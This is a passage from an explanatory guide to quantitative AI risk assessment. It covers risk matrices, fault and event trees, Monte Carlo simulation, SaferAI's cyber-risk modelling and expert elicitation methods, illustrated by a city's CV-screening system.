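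A risk with severity 0.35 has likelihood 0.40. Both are low, so the matrix rates the risk low, and the product is 0.14. A risk with severity 0.10 has likelihood 0.65, so it is rated medium, but its product is only 0.065. The same happens along the whole line, where severity and likelihood add up to 0.75, because the product is largest in the middle, where both values are low. Whenever this matrix gives two of these risks different ratings, it puts them in the wrong order, whereas ordering them at random would be right half the time.

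In real risk registers, likelihood and severity are often negatively correlated. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains that organisations have already made many of the most serious events rare. The researchers tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. The risks in the low category differed in size by a factor of 1,000, but every medium risk was larger than every low one. The matrix rated a smaller risk above a larger one only when the researchers added invented data points that fitted the same trend.

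This is mildly reassuring, but the real data included no high risks and very few medium ones, so they barely tested the matrix. The data also show that although multiplying frequency by severity avoids the faults of the grid, the ranking still depends on a judgement about severity. The researchers gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and Epstein–Barr virus, a very common infection, a severity of 100. The expected harm was then 0.1 for HIV and 90 for Epstein–Barr. Someone who considered HIV a million times worse than Epstein–Barr, instead of a thousand times, would reverse that order.

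### Why people still use matrices

Matrices are quick and easy to use, and assessors can fill them in with little data. Talbot adds that they keep a workshop on track, give some consistency in setting priorities and show complex information at a glance. They also prompt discussion, which Talbot thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. In the city's case, the recruiter and the equality officer might not have discovered that they disagreed about severity if they hadn't had to choose a cell.

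Talbot also replies to the critics that testing a poorly defined matrix separately from its inputs doesn't reflect real use. This somewhat weakens the objection based on the 10% figure, because a real register isn't a random sample of risks. It doesn't resolve the reversal between risks A and B, because their bands had exact limits.

Scarce data is a weaker reason for using a matrix than it seems, because an assessor who chooses "unlikely (5–30%)" has already given a numerical range and could enter it in a simulation instead of converting it to a level. Severity is harder to quantify. A matrix lets the city rate a loss of dignity without inventing a number for it, which is probably the best reason to keep one.

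Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that risk matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

### How well readers understand them

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with members of the UK public. Participants saw one or two hypothetical flood risks and answered 18 questions comparing them, such as which risk's likelihood had been reduced the most. Each step up the likelihood scale meant a roughly fivefold increase, as in the UK's National Risk Register.

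In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short text. Average scores out of 18 were 7.60 for the standard matrix, 7.20 for the one with square cells, 7.75 for the one with growing cells and 7.21 for the text. Only people who saw the matrix with growing cells scored significantly higher than those who saw the text, and the difference was small.

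The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels on the axes. Some participants saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the previous one. Participants averaged 7.61 with the 1–5 labels and 10.39 with the 1–625 labels. The advantage remained when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the labels. Moving the explanation of the levels from a separate key onto the axes made no significant difference overall.

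The city should change the labels wherever each level of its scale is a multiple of the one below, since this costs nothing. But even the better group answered only 58% of the questions correctly. Most participants were new to matrices, and experienced users may respond differently. Reading a finished matrix, which the experiments tested, is also easier than placing risks in one or deciding what to do about them.

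### Repairs and remaining faults

Krisper points out that some methods add the numbered levels for likelihood and severity and others multiply them, and the choice can change the ranking. If the city multiplies, a risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, and a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. If it adds, the first risk scores 6 and the second scores 5.

Adding the likelihood and severity scores is justified if every step on both scales multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. If each level covers a tenfold range, moving up one level on either scale raises the expected harm roughly tenfold. Risks whose total scores differ by two or more are then always in the right order. When the totals differ by one, the lower-scored risk can have up to ten times the expected harm of the higher-scored one, and risks with the same total can differ by a factor of up to 100.

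Other changes make ratings more consistent or easier to check. New South Wales has replaced what its Office for AI called "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a process that sets the level of oversight automatically, as iTnews reports in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. This stops departments from interpreting the same answers differently, though the answers can still be wrong. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a framework for issuing warnings that forecasters can evaluate consistently. The city could similarly check, after a few years, whether the harms it had called "unlikely" occurred in 5–30% of cases.

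A matrix cannot add up many small risks, show how uncertain a rating is, or account for risks that occur together, whatever labels or bands it uses. The city can still use one to decide which risks need closer study, as long as it keeps the original estimates and ranges in the register. If a risk is near the border of a band, the city should check whether moving it one level changes the rating. When choosing between two safeguards, the city should compare how much harm each would prevent, because halving wrongful rejections may leave the matrix rating unchanged.

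## Modelling the steps from an AI system to a harm

Every rating needs a likelihood for the harm as a whole, which the city can seldom observe directly. For example, nobody has counted the suitable applicants who lose an interview because of the screening system. But the city can find out how often an unusual CV arrives, how often the language model misjudges one and how often a recruiter notices the mistake. A risk model describes such steps and gives a number for each. The register's figure of 5 wrongful rejections a year came from a very simple risk model.

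### Why assessors split a harm into steps

Suppose 2% of the city's 40,000 applications include a CV in an unusual format, such as a two-column layout or a scanned page. The language model has a 25% chance of scoring such a CV low enough to make a suitable applicant look unsuitable. The recruiter then has a 60% chance of missing the error.

| Step | Chance | Applicants a year |
|---|---|---|
| Someone applies | | 40,000 |
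| The CV has an unusual format | 2% | 800 |
| The language model scores it too low | 25% | 200 |
| The recruiter misses the error | 60% | 120 |

The result is 120 wrongful rejections a year, compared with 5 from false statements in summaries. The city set its threshold of 2 a year for rejections caused by false statements, but it could hardly defend accepting 120 from another fault in the same system.

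Splitting the harm into steps lets people estimate the steps they know about. The software company can test how the language model scores scanned pages, and the head of recruitment can watch how recruiters work. The split also shows where a safeguard would help. Because the chances of the steps multiply, halving any one of them halves the chance of the harm, so the city can start with whichever is cheapest to change. That is probably the first step, since an online form with fixed fields would get rid of most unusual formats.

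Splitting a risk model into more steps does not always improve it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method developed at SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. The SaferAI team finds narrow steps easier to estimate and to match with particular tests. But an expert who judges whether a state's hackers will get into a network draws on everything they know, including routes they might not think to list. A risk model that lists the routes will miss some. Experts who estimate narrow steps may also picture different attacks, in which case their combined estimate describes an attack that none of them had in mind. The team therefore stops splitting a step once an expert can estimate it. It also leaves a step whole if there are data on how often the step succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

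### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with the harm and works backward to its causes. At each stage the assessor asks what would have to go wrong, and whether all of the causes are necessary (an AND gate) or any one is enough (an OR gate). For causes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the gates are:

AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The harm at the top of the city's tree is that a suitable applicant is rejected because of the system. An OR gate below it joins two routes, one starting with a false statement in the summary and the other with a low score for an unusual CV. Each route has an AND gate because the recruiter also has to miss the error. For a single application, the chance of harm is 0.0125% by the first route and 0.3% by the second. Both chances are so small that the OR gate gives almost the same result as adding them, about 0.3125%, or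 125 wrongful rejections a year.

The tree also shows the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm, which engineers call minimal cut sets. In the city's tree, each of these includes a recruiter missing an error, so better checking would reduce the risk by both routes.

An event tree runs forward from a first failure and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. The city could start with the 200 CVs that the language model scores too low. Recruiters notice 80 of these errors. Suppose that 10% of the other 120 applicants ask for a second reading and get their place back before someone else is hired. The tree then ends in three outcomes: 80 errors that do not harm the applicant, 12 rejections that the city reverses, and 108 lost chances. The city can give each outcome its own severity, whereas the fault tree gives one probability for one harm.

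A fault tree leaves out harms that nobody thought to put at the top, and an event tree leaves out first failures that nobody thought of. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both methods, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

### When one step affects another

The figure of 120 is right only if recruiters miss 60% of the errors in real use. Suppose the city measured that rate in a training exercise, where recruiters knew that some scores were wrong. In their daily work, they see the score first and tend to defer to it. If they miss 90% of the errors, the city has 180 wrongful rejections a year with the same language model.

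For three events A, B and C, the correct calculation is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term is the chance that a recruiter misses the error given that the CV is unusual and its score is too low. An assessor can replace this term with the recruiters' general error rate only if the recruiters' errors are independent of the score.

Dependence can also make an extra safeguard look much better than it is. Suppose the city doubles the checking work by having a second recruiter check every rejection. If that recruiter also misses 60% of errors, independently of the first, the total drops from 120 to 72. But both recruiters see the same low score and work to the same deadline. If the second misses 95% of the errors that got past the first, the total drops only to 114.

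Wrongly assuming that steps are independent can cause larger errors in longer chains. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If they all depend on the same skill, so that an attacker manages either all five or none, it succeeds 50% of the time.

Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models of AI assume the quantities in them are independent, which is "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Modelling the links between quantities is laborious, because n quantities form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 10 pairs for five quantities and 45 for ten. The strength of each link is also uncertain, sometimes too uncertain to be worth including. Modelling the shared cause takes less work.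 If deadlines explain most missed errors, the city can run the calculation once for busy weeks and once for quiet ones, then add the results.

### Simulating the uncertainty

So far each step has had a single number, but the city knows none of them exactly. Suppose it is 90% confident of each of these ranges:

| Input | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of CVs with an unusual format | 2% | 1–4% |
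| Chance that the language model scores one too low | 25% | 12.5–50% |
| Chance that the recruiter misses the error | 60% | 40–90% |

Multiplying the three low ends gives 20 wrongful rejections a year, and multiplying the three high ends gives 720. Neither is likely, because all three guesses would have to be badly off in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value from each range, multiplying the three values, and repeating this thousands of times. Values near the best guesses are drawn more often. With lognormal distributions, which spread out from the best guess by a factor instead of a fixed amount, 90% of the results fall between about 40 and 350.

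The average total is nearly 150, not 120, because the high results lie further from the middle than the low ones. A city that multiplied its three best guesses would therefore understate its expected harm.

The simulation also shows which measurement to make first. Staff could count the unusual formats in last year's files, and if the count confirmed 2%, the range would narrow to between about 55 and 270. The range also depends on whether the three guesses are independent. If the same optimistic manager supplied them all, they may all be too low, and the true range is closer to 20–720.

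### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI published its method in December 2025, mainly for severe risks from general-purpose AI such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. In cybercrime, combining types of attacker, target and attack can give 560 of them, so assessors keep a few that are plausible, mostly common already, and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
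3. Estimate a baseline, meaning the value of each parameter without AI, from past cases and statistics.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Estimate how each parameter would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Experts, or language models playing experts, supply these numbers.
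6. Simulate the total.

The made-up figures below show the calculation for one kind of ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays.

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group a year | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6% | × 1.2 |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 |
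| Expected damage a year | $20 million | $47.5 million | × 2.4 |

None of the four changes is large, but together they more than double the damage. An assessor who looked only at how much AI raises an attack's chance of success would have found an increase of a fifth.

Linking the parameters to benchmark scores lets assessors update the estimate for a new AI system from its score, without consulting the experts again. But the estimate then depends heavily on the benchmark, and a score on hacking puzzles, for example, is weak evidence of how many more people will take up extortion.

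Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review would catch errors in their baselines. They secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer.

They don't claim that the method works for bias or effects on jobs, so the city can't treat it as a proven way to assess its screening system. But the city already needs a human baseline and can use it in the same way. If recruiters working without the language model would wrongly reject 40 (5%) of the 800 applicants with unusual CVs each year, the system adds 80 wrongful rejections a year, not 120.

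### The trial on nine kinds of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, attackers with AI caused more expected damage than attackers without it. Expected damage increased most for phishing by amateurs, partly because AI helps them write personalised emails and gather information about targets. The added risk did not come mainly from any one parameter, and it showed no clear pattern by attackers' skill.

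The estimated damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because the language models simulating experts predicted that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. A flaw in the method also contributed. The baselines had long tails of very high values, which raised their averages, and the simulated experts often replaced these baselines with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. This could lower the average even without a prediction that attacks would become less harmful. Since human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, neither decrease is good evidence that AI makes such attacks less dangerous.

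The capability data are from October 2025, and AI systems have improved a lot since then. Murray and colleagues also estimated the damage if AI could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks they used, and the totals were significantly higher. Those estimates are probably more relevant now.

Some assumptions raise the totals, including that attackers have full use of the AI system with no working safeguards and that defenders don't respond with better defences. Others lower the totals, such as leaving out entirely new kinds of attack. The simulation covers only uncertainty about average damage, so it probably understates rare, enormous losses. The baseline data are also patchy, because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet.

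The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but consider the results useful for comparisons, such as which attacks to defend against first. That is sensible, although even comparisons between scenarios are unreliable when the method can turn an increase into a decrease.

### Bands instead of exact probabilities

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method used in the nuclear and aerospace industries. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely a complex system is to fail by combining the failure rates of its parts. For a power grid, an engineer can map the generators, lines and breakers and work out how they depend on one another. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with every new release.

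The adapted version asks assessors to go through a long list of an AI system's features, covering what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they trace pathways forward to possible harms and backward from harms to their causes. They then place each scenario in a broad band for likelihood and in one of six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and record their evidence and assumptions. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates.

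SaferAI studies a few scenarios in detail, while Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately give up depth for broader coverage. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their approach is a reasonable place to start with a new system whose worst failures nobody has identified. An assessor could then model the most worrying scenarios in detail, as SaferAI does.

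The bands often cover a tenfold range or more, so they don't imply that the probability of an unprecedented event is known precisely. Like the cells of a risk matrix, they also hide differences. If one band covers 100 to 999 wrongful rejections, 120 and 180 look the same. Bands suit the final estimate better than the inputs. If the city knew each of its three percentages only to within a factor of ten (1–10% for the format, 10–100% for each of the other two), the estimate would range from 4 to 4,000 wrongful rejections a year.

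### The false-precision objection

Critics of quantitative risk models object that the numbers look more reliable than they are. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The total can't be more reliable than the steps and numbers that go into it.
2. For many AI harms, the list of steps is incomplete and most of the numbers are guesses.
3. Multiplying or simulating guesses adds no evidence about the world.
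4. Readers trust a detailed calculation more than a plain admission that nobody knows.
5. So risk models make decision-makers more confident than the evidence justifies.

The first premise is roughly right. The city's total could be wrong by a factor of nearly 3 in either direction, while its least certain inputs could be wrong by a factor of 2. But the city needs an estimate, and a manager who guessed the total without looking at the steps could easily be further off.

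How accurate the second premise is depends on the harm. It describes estimates for an AI-assisted biological attack fairly well, but it fits the city's case poorly because staff could measure all three inputs within a few weeks.

The third premise is true, but a calculation can show that someone's beliefs conflict. A manager who calls wrongful rejections rare but also accepts the 2%, the 25% and the 60% has to give up either that claim or one of the figures.

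The fourth premise is a claim about readers that also worries people who build risk models. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* doubted that the available data justified more complex models, and Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail may give "a false sense of accuracy". Reporting "40 to 350" instead of "120" partly addresses this, but a range can still mislead if the risk model leaves out an important route to the harm.

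Murray and colleagues reply that people can correct a stated number if it turns out to be wrong. If a risk model forecasts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and no rise follows, someone has to review the inputs, but a forecast of "significantly" more damage would fit almost any outcome. Numbers also make disagreements easier to locate. An equality officer who thinks recruiters miss 90% of errors can point to the 60% and show that the total should be 180, whereas two people who disagree about a "medium" rating may never find out why they disagree.

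This reply is convincing for harms that happen often enough to count. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because the harm would occur before anyone learned that the number was wrong. Even in cybercrime, AI systems and attackers' methods change at the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused a rise in damage. The objection therefore supports showing ranges and sources, and not basing a decision on a single figure. It doesn't justify returning to verbal ratings, which depend on the same guesses without showing them.

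### Checking a risk model without waiting for the harm

The hardest open problem is validation, meaning checking whether a risk model's estimates match what happens. Insurers can compare a flood model with decades of flood records. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes that have not occurred, and risk models are partly meant to estimate the risk before they do. The workshop's 22 experts did not resolve this. People who developed SaferAI's method and the banded approach co-wrote the resulting paper, published in September 2026, so the doubts do not come only from outside critics.

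An assessor can vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes. If even a large error in one number barely affects the total, there is little need to improve it. An assessor can also check whether different experts' estimates produce the same ranking of the most important inputs. A risk model that passes both checks is stable but may still be wrong.

Testing individual steps gives better evidence. For example, researchers can give novice hackers a task with and without an AI system and compare the difference in performance with the difference estimated in the risk model. SaferAI would like to publish its forecasts before such trials so that no one can adjust the forecasts afterwards.

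Experts also disagree about how to use several risk models together. Jackson and colleagues favour building more than one, as climate scientists do. A decision-maker may only need to know which safeguard prevents the most harm, and two models might give the same result on that even if their totals for yearly damage are very different. However, the shared result is weak evidence if both models leave out the same route to harm or rely on the same experts.

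Most risk models cover only some of the ways a harm could happen, so their totals are closer to a minimum than a best estimate. Such a total can show that a system exceeds a risk threshold, but not that it is below one. The city's total of 125 wrongful rejections, for instance, excludes any that result from lower scores for career breaks.

Many risk models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Recruiters may also check less after six months of mostly accurate scores, and the 60% could rise towards 90%. The workshop participants generally preferred to update a risk model when the evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than only on fixed dates.

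Unlike anyone modelling a catastrophe, the city can directly test the step it is least sure of. Staff could take 100 old applications from suitable people with unusual CVs, lower their scores, and mix them in with the recruiters' current work. Recruiters should reject between about 50 and 70 of the 100 if they miss 60% of such errors, and between about 84 and 96 if they miss 90%. These ranges don't overlap, so one test would probably show whether 120 or 180 is closer to the truth, and no applicant would lose a job because of it.

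## Asking experts for probabilities

The city can test how often recruiters miss an error, but it can't test software that doesn't exist yet. Suppose it wants to know how likely an update in the next twelve months is to make the model give lower scores to people with career breaks. The software company has released too few updates for a useful base rate, so the city has to ask people who know how such updates go wrong. It can do this through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' numerical judgements. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, explain that elicitation is usually used when the data are missing or uninformative but somebody still has to make a decision.

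*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) warns against relying on a single expert and against group biases such as forced consensus. These are risks of the simplest approaches, phoning one specialist or calling a meeting. If the city's IT director speaks first in a meeting, two junior analysts will probably settle near the director's number, and the three estimates will reflect only one opinion.

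### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

In a Delphi study, the organiser collects each expert's numbers and reasons separately, shows them to everyone without names, and asks again, often for several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for rank to influence the result. Sharing reasons helps because some experts disagree only because they have understood the question differently. For example, one may count any drop in score, while another counts only a drop large enough to lose someone an interview. Once they notice the difference, they can answer the same question.

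The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi method in which the experts also talk to each other. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, explain how to run it, and Murray and colleagues followed it for SaferAI's risk models:

1. Investigate: each expert reads the background material, makes a first estimate alone and writes down the reasons.
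2. Discuss: the organiser compiles the answers, and the experts discuss them, mainly where they disagree most.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second estimate alone. Nobody has to agree with the group or change their mind.
4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the second estimates.

For every estimate, the expert gives, in this order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it when they add a range.

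Experts choose their own confidence levels, so their ranges aren't directly comparable. Suppose one expert gives a range of 5% to 20%, a best guess of 10% and a confidence of 60%. To turn this into a 90% range, organisers commonly multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower distance grows from 5 points to 7.5 and the upper from 10 to 15, which gives a range of 2.5% to 25%. This method is crude, but it is better than treating a 60% range and a 90% range as equivalent.

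### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The test questions come from the same field as the real ones, but only the organiser knows the answers. For example, the city could ask how much the last update changed the average score of 200 test CVs, or what share of last year's applicants had a career break.

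For each question, an expert typically gives three values. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. Over many questions, the truth should therefore fall into the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If p stands for these expected shares and s for the observed ones, the mismatch is:

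I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The mismatch is zero if the shares are equal. For N questions, the organiser multiplies it by 2N and looks up the result in a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). This gives the approximate chance that a well-calibrated expert, one whose stated probabilities match how often things turn out true, would do at least this badly through bad luck. That chance is the expert's calibration score. Here are two invented experts who answered ten questions:

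| | Truth below the range | In the lower part | In the upper part | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.0001 |

Expert B's ranges missed the true value seven times out of ten, when they should have missed it about once. An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Without the information score, an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

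Organisers can combine the two approaches. Hemming and co-workers describe a reliability assessment in which the Australian Department of Defence used both IDEA and Cooke's method. The main difficulty is finding test questions that resemble the real ones. This is easy for the city, because it has files that nobody outside has seen. It is much harder for an AI-assisted pandemic, because an expert who knows how many ransomware attacks happened last year may still know little about whether AI could help start a pandemic.

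### Two averages of the same three answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of an update that penalises career breaks at 1%, 2% and 30%. The arithmetic mean, their sum divided by three, is 11%. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 3.9%. In the previous example, such an update led to 200 wrongful rejections, a harm the city rated as moderate.

| Method | Combined chance | Expected wrongful rejections | Rating in the Australian matrix |
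|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 11% | 22 | Medium |
| Geometric mean | 3.9% | 8 | Low |

The choice depends on why the experts disagree. If they have different theories of how updates go wrong, and the city can't tell which theory is right, the arithmetic mean is appropriate because it gives each theory a one-in-three chance. If they share a theory but their answers are noisy, with one too high by some factor and another too low, the geometric mean is better. Both have weaknesses. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answer. If the first expert had said zero, it would still be 10.7%, but the geometric mean would be zero regardless of the other two answers.

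If performance weighting gave the third expert a weight of 60% and the other two 20% each, the weighted arithmetic mean would be 18.6%.

Before averaging the estimates, the city should ask the third expert why they said 30%. They may have heard that the company plans to retrain the model on past hiring decisions. If so, the other two will probably raise their estimates. The city should also keep all three answers in the register, because 11% alone looks as if the experts roughly agree, when two think the risk is small and one thinks it is large.

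### What 272 experts said about catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three rounds between September and November 2025 and published it in June 2026. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if no new safeguards were introduced. The study defined catastrophic harm as, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that are good at things like deception, weapons design or copying themselves.

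| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | 95% interval for that average | With cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

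These figures are good evidence that many people who work on AI risk take catastrophe seriously and expect ordinary precautions to help. As Saeri and colleagues write, the averages summarise belief and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". The 95% intervals show only how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, so a larger panel would narrow them even if everyone on it were wrong.

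An average also hides how much the experts disagree. If four-fifths of a panel said 5% and the rest said 87.5%, the average would be 21.5%, even though nobody gave that estimate. The experts did disagree sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

Readers also can't combine the probabilities of the 24 risks into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the risks are probably correlated, and some overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon could count under either of the first two rows. The study didn't include a question about the combined chance.

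### How recruitment, wording and scale may have moved the figures

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through direct invitations, other experts' recommendations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people invited through the first two routes, for which responses could be tracked, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Worried people may be more likely to reply, which would raise the average estimate. For example, if half of those invited would say 5% and half would say 25%, the average would be 15%, but it would rise to about 18% if the second group were twice as likely to reply. Letting experts rate only their own subjects may have had a similar effect, because people often choose a subject that worries them. It was still a reasonable choice, because it excluded ratings from people who knew nothing about the subject.

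The estimates also depend on the scenario. The 21.5% is for a scenario in which organisations and governments carry on as now and add no new safeguards for AI, so someone who expects new safeguards could agree with it and still forecast a lower chance. The second scenario included "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", which different experts may have taken to mean quite different policies.

The framing of a survey question can also make its answers easy to misread. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and the public about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers noticed a problem with one question. It asked for a metaprediction, meaning a forecast of what other people will judge to be true, so an answer of 20% doesn't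 mean that the respondent sees a 20% chance of the event.

The answer format may also have raised the Delphi figures. People who divide 100 points among listed options, as these experts did, tend to give some to every option. An expert with no idea might give each of the five levels of harm 20 points, which would put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The experts' answers for the worst risks leaned towards the severe end, so they weren't just spreading their points evenly. But the tendency to give every option some points may help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24 risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy, even with safeguards. A direct question about the chance of a million deaths would probably have produced lower numbers.

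The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages, but it is still rough, because the intervals for the top risks overlap so much that their order could easily change.

### SaferAI's nine cybersecurity experts

Detailed questions make elicitation demanding, as SaferAI's panel shows. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts about one ransomware scenario, and nine took part. Each expert had to estimate ten parameters at five levels of AI ability, giving four numbers for each of the 50 estimates, and then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters. One risk model could take up to a month of part-time work.

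The researchers checked whether the experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. An expert whose estimate is far from those of eight equally informed colleagues has a reason to give a wider range. For each expert, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. A correlation of 1 means the ranges always widened as the distance grew, and 0 means there was no relationship. The nine correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so at least one expert was about as certain when disagreeing with the group as when agreeing with it.

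This tests consistency. All nine experts could be wrong, and someone with better information than the rest would be right to stay confident, so the city shouldn't use such scores as weights.

Some errors were simpler. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. An organiser can catch such errors by checking the first-round answers and asking about any that look odd. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%.

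The experiment with falsified estimates tested a single reviewer of the baseline figures, not this panel. Murray and colleagues warned him that some values might be false. They had changed the chance that attackers manage to run their software on a victim's computers from 50% to 85%, for instance, and the reviewer called this "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. All his objections were in the direction of the original values. However, a warned reviewer looks harder than usual, and we would need to know how many of the nine genuine values he also objected to before we could tell whether he was discerning or critical of everything.

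### How accurate forecasts about AI have been

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

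Across all the subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon from the air. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple formulas, one based on no change and one that extended the current trend. The city should use both formulas before it pays a panel, since they cost almost nothing.

Forecasts for 2025 were better on test scores than on effects in the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with the results. Some of them were:

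| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems solved (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software faults repaired (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking puzzles solved (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

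The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", but OpenAI did raise it. Most had underestimated how much AI could help people without specialist training. One participant, who scored their own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had likewise forecast revenue much too low, but test scores somewhat too high.

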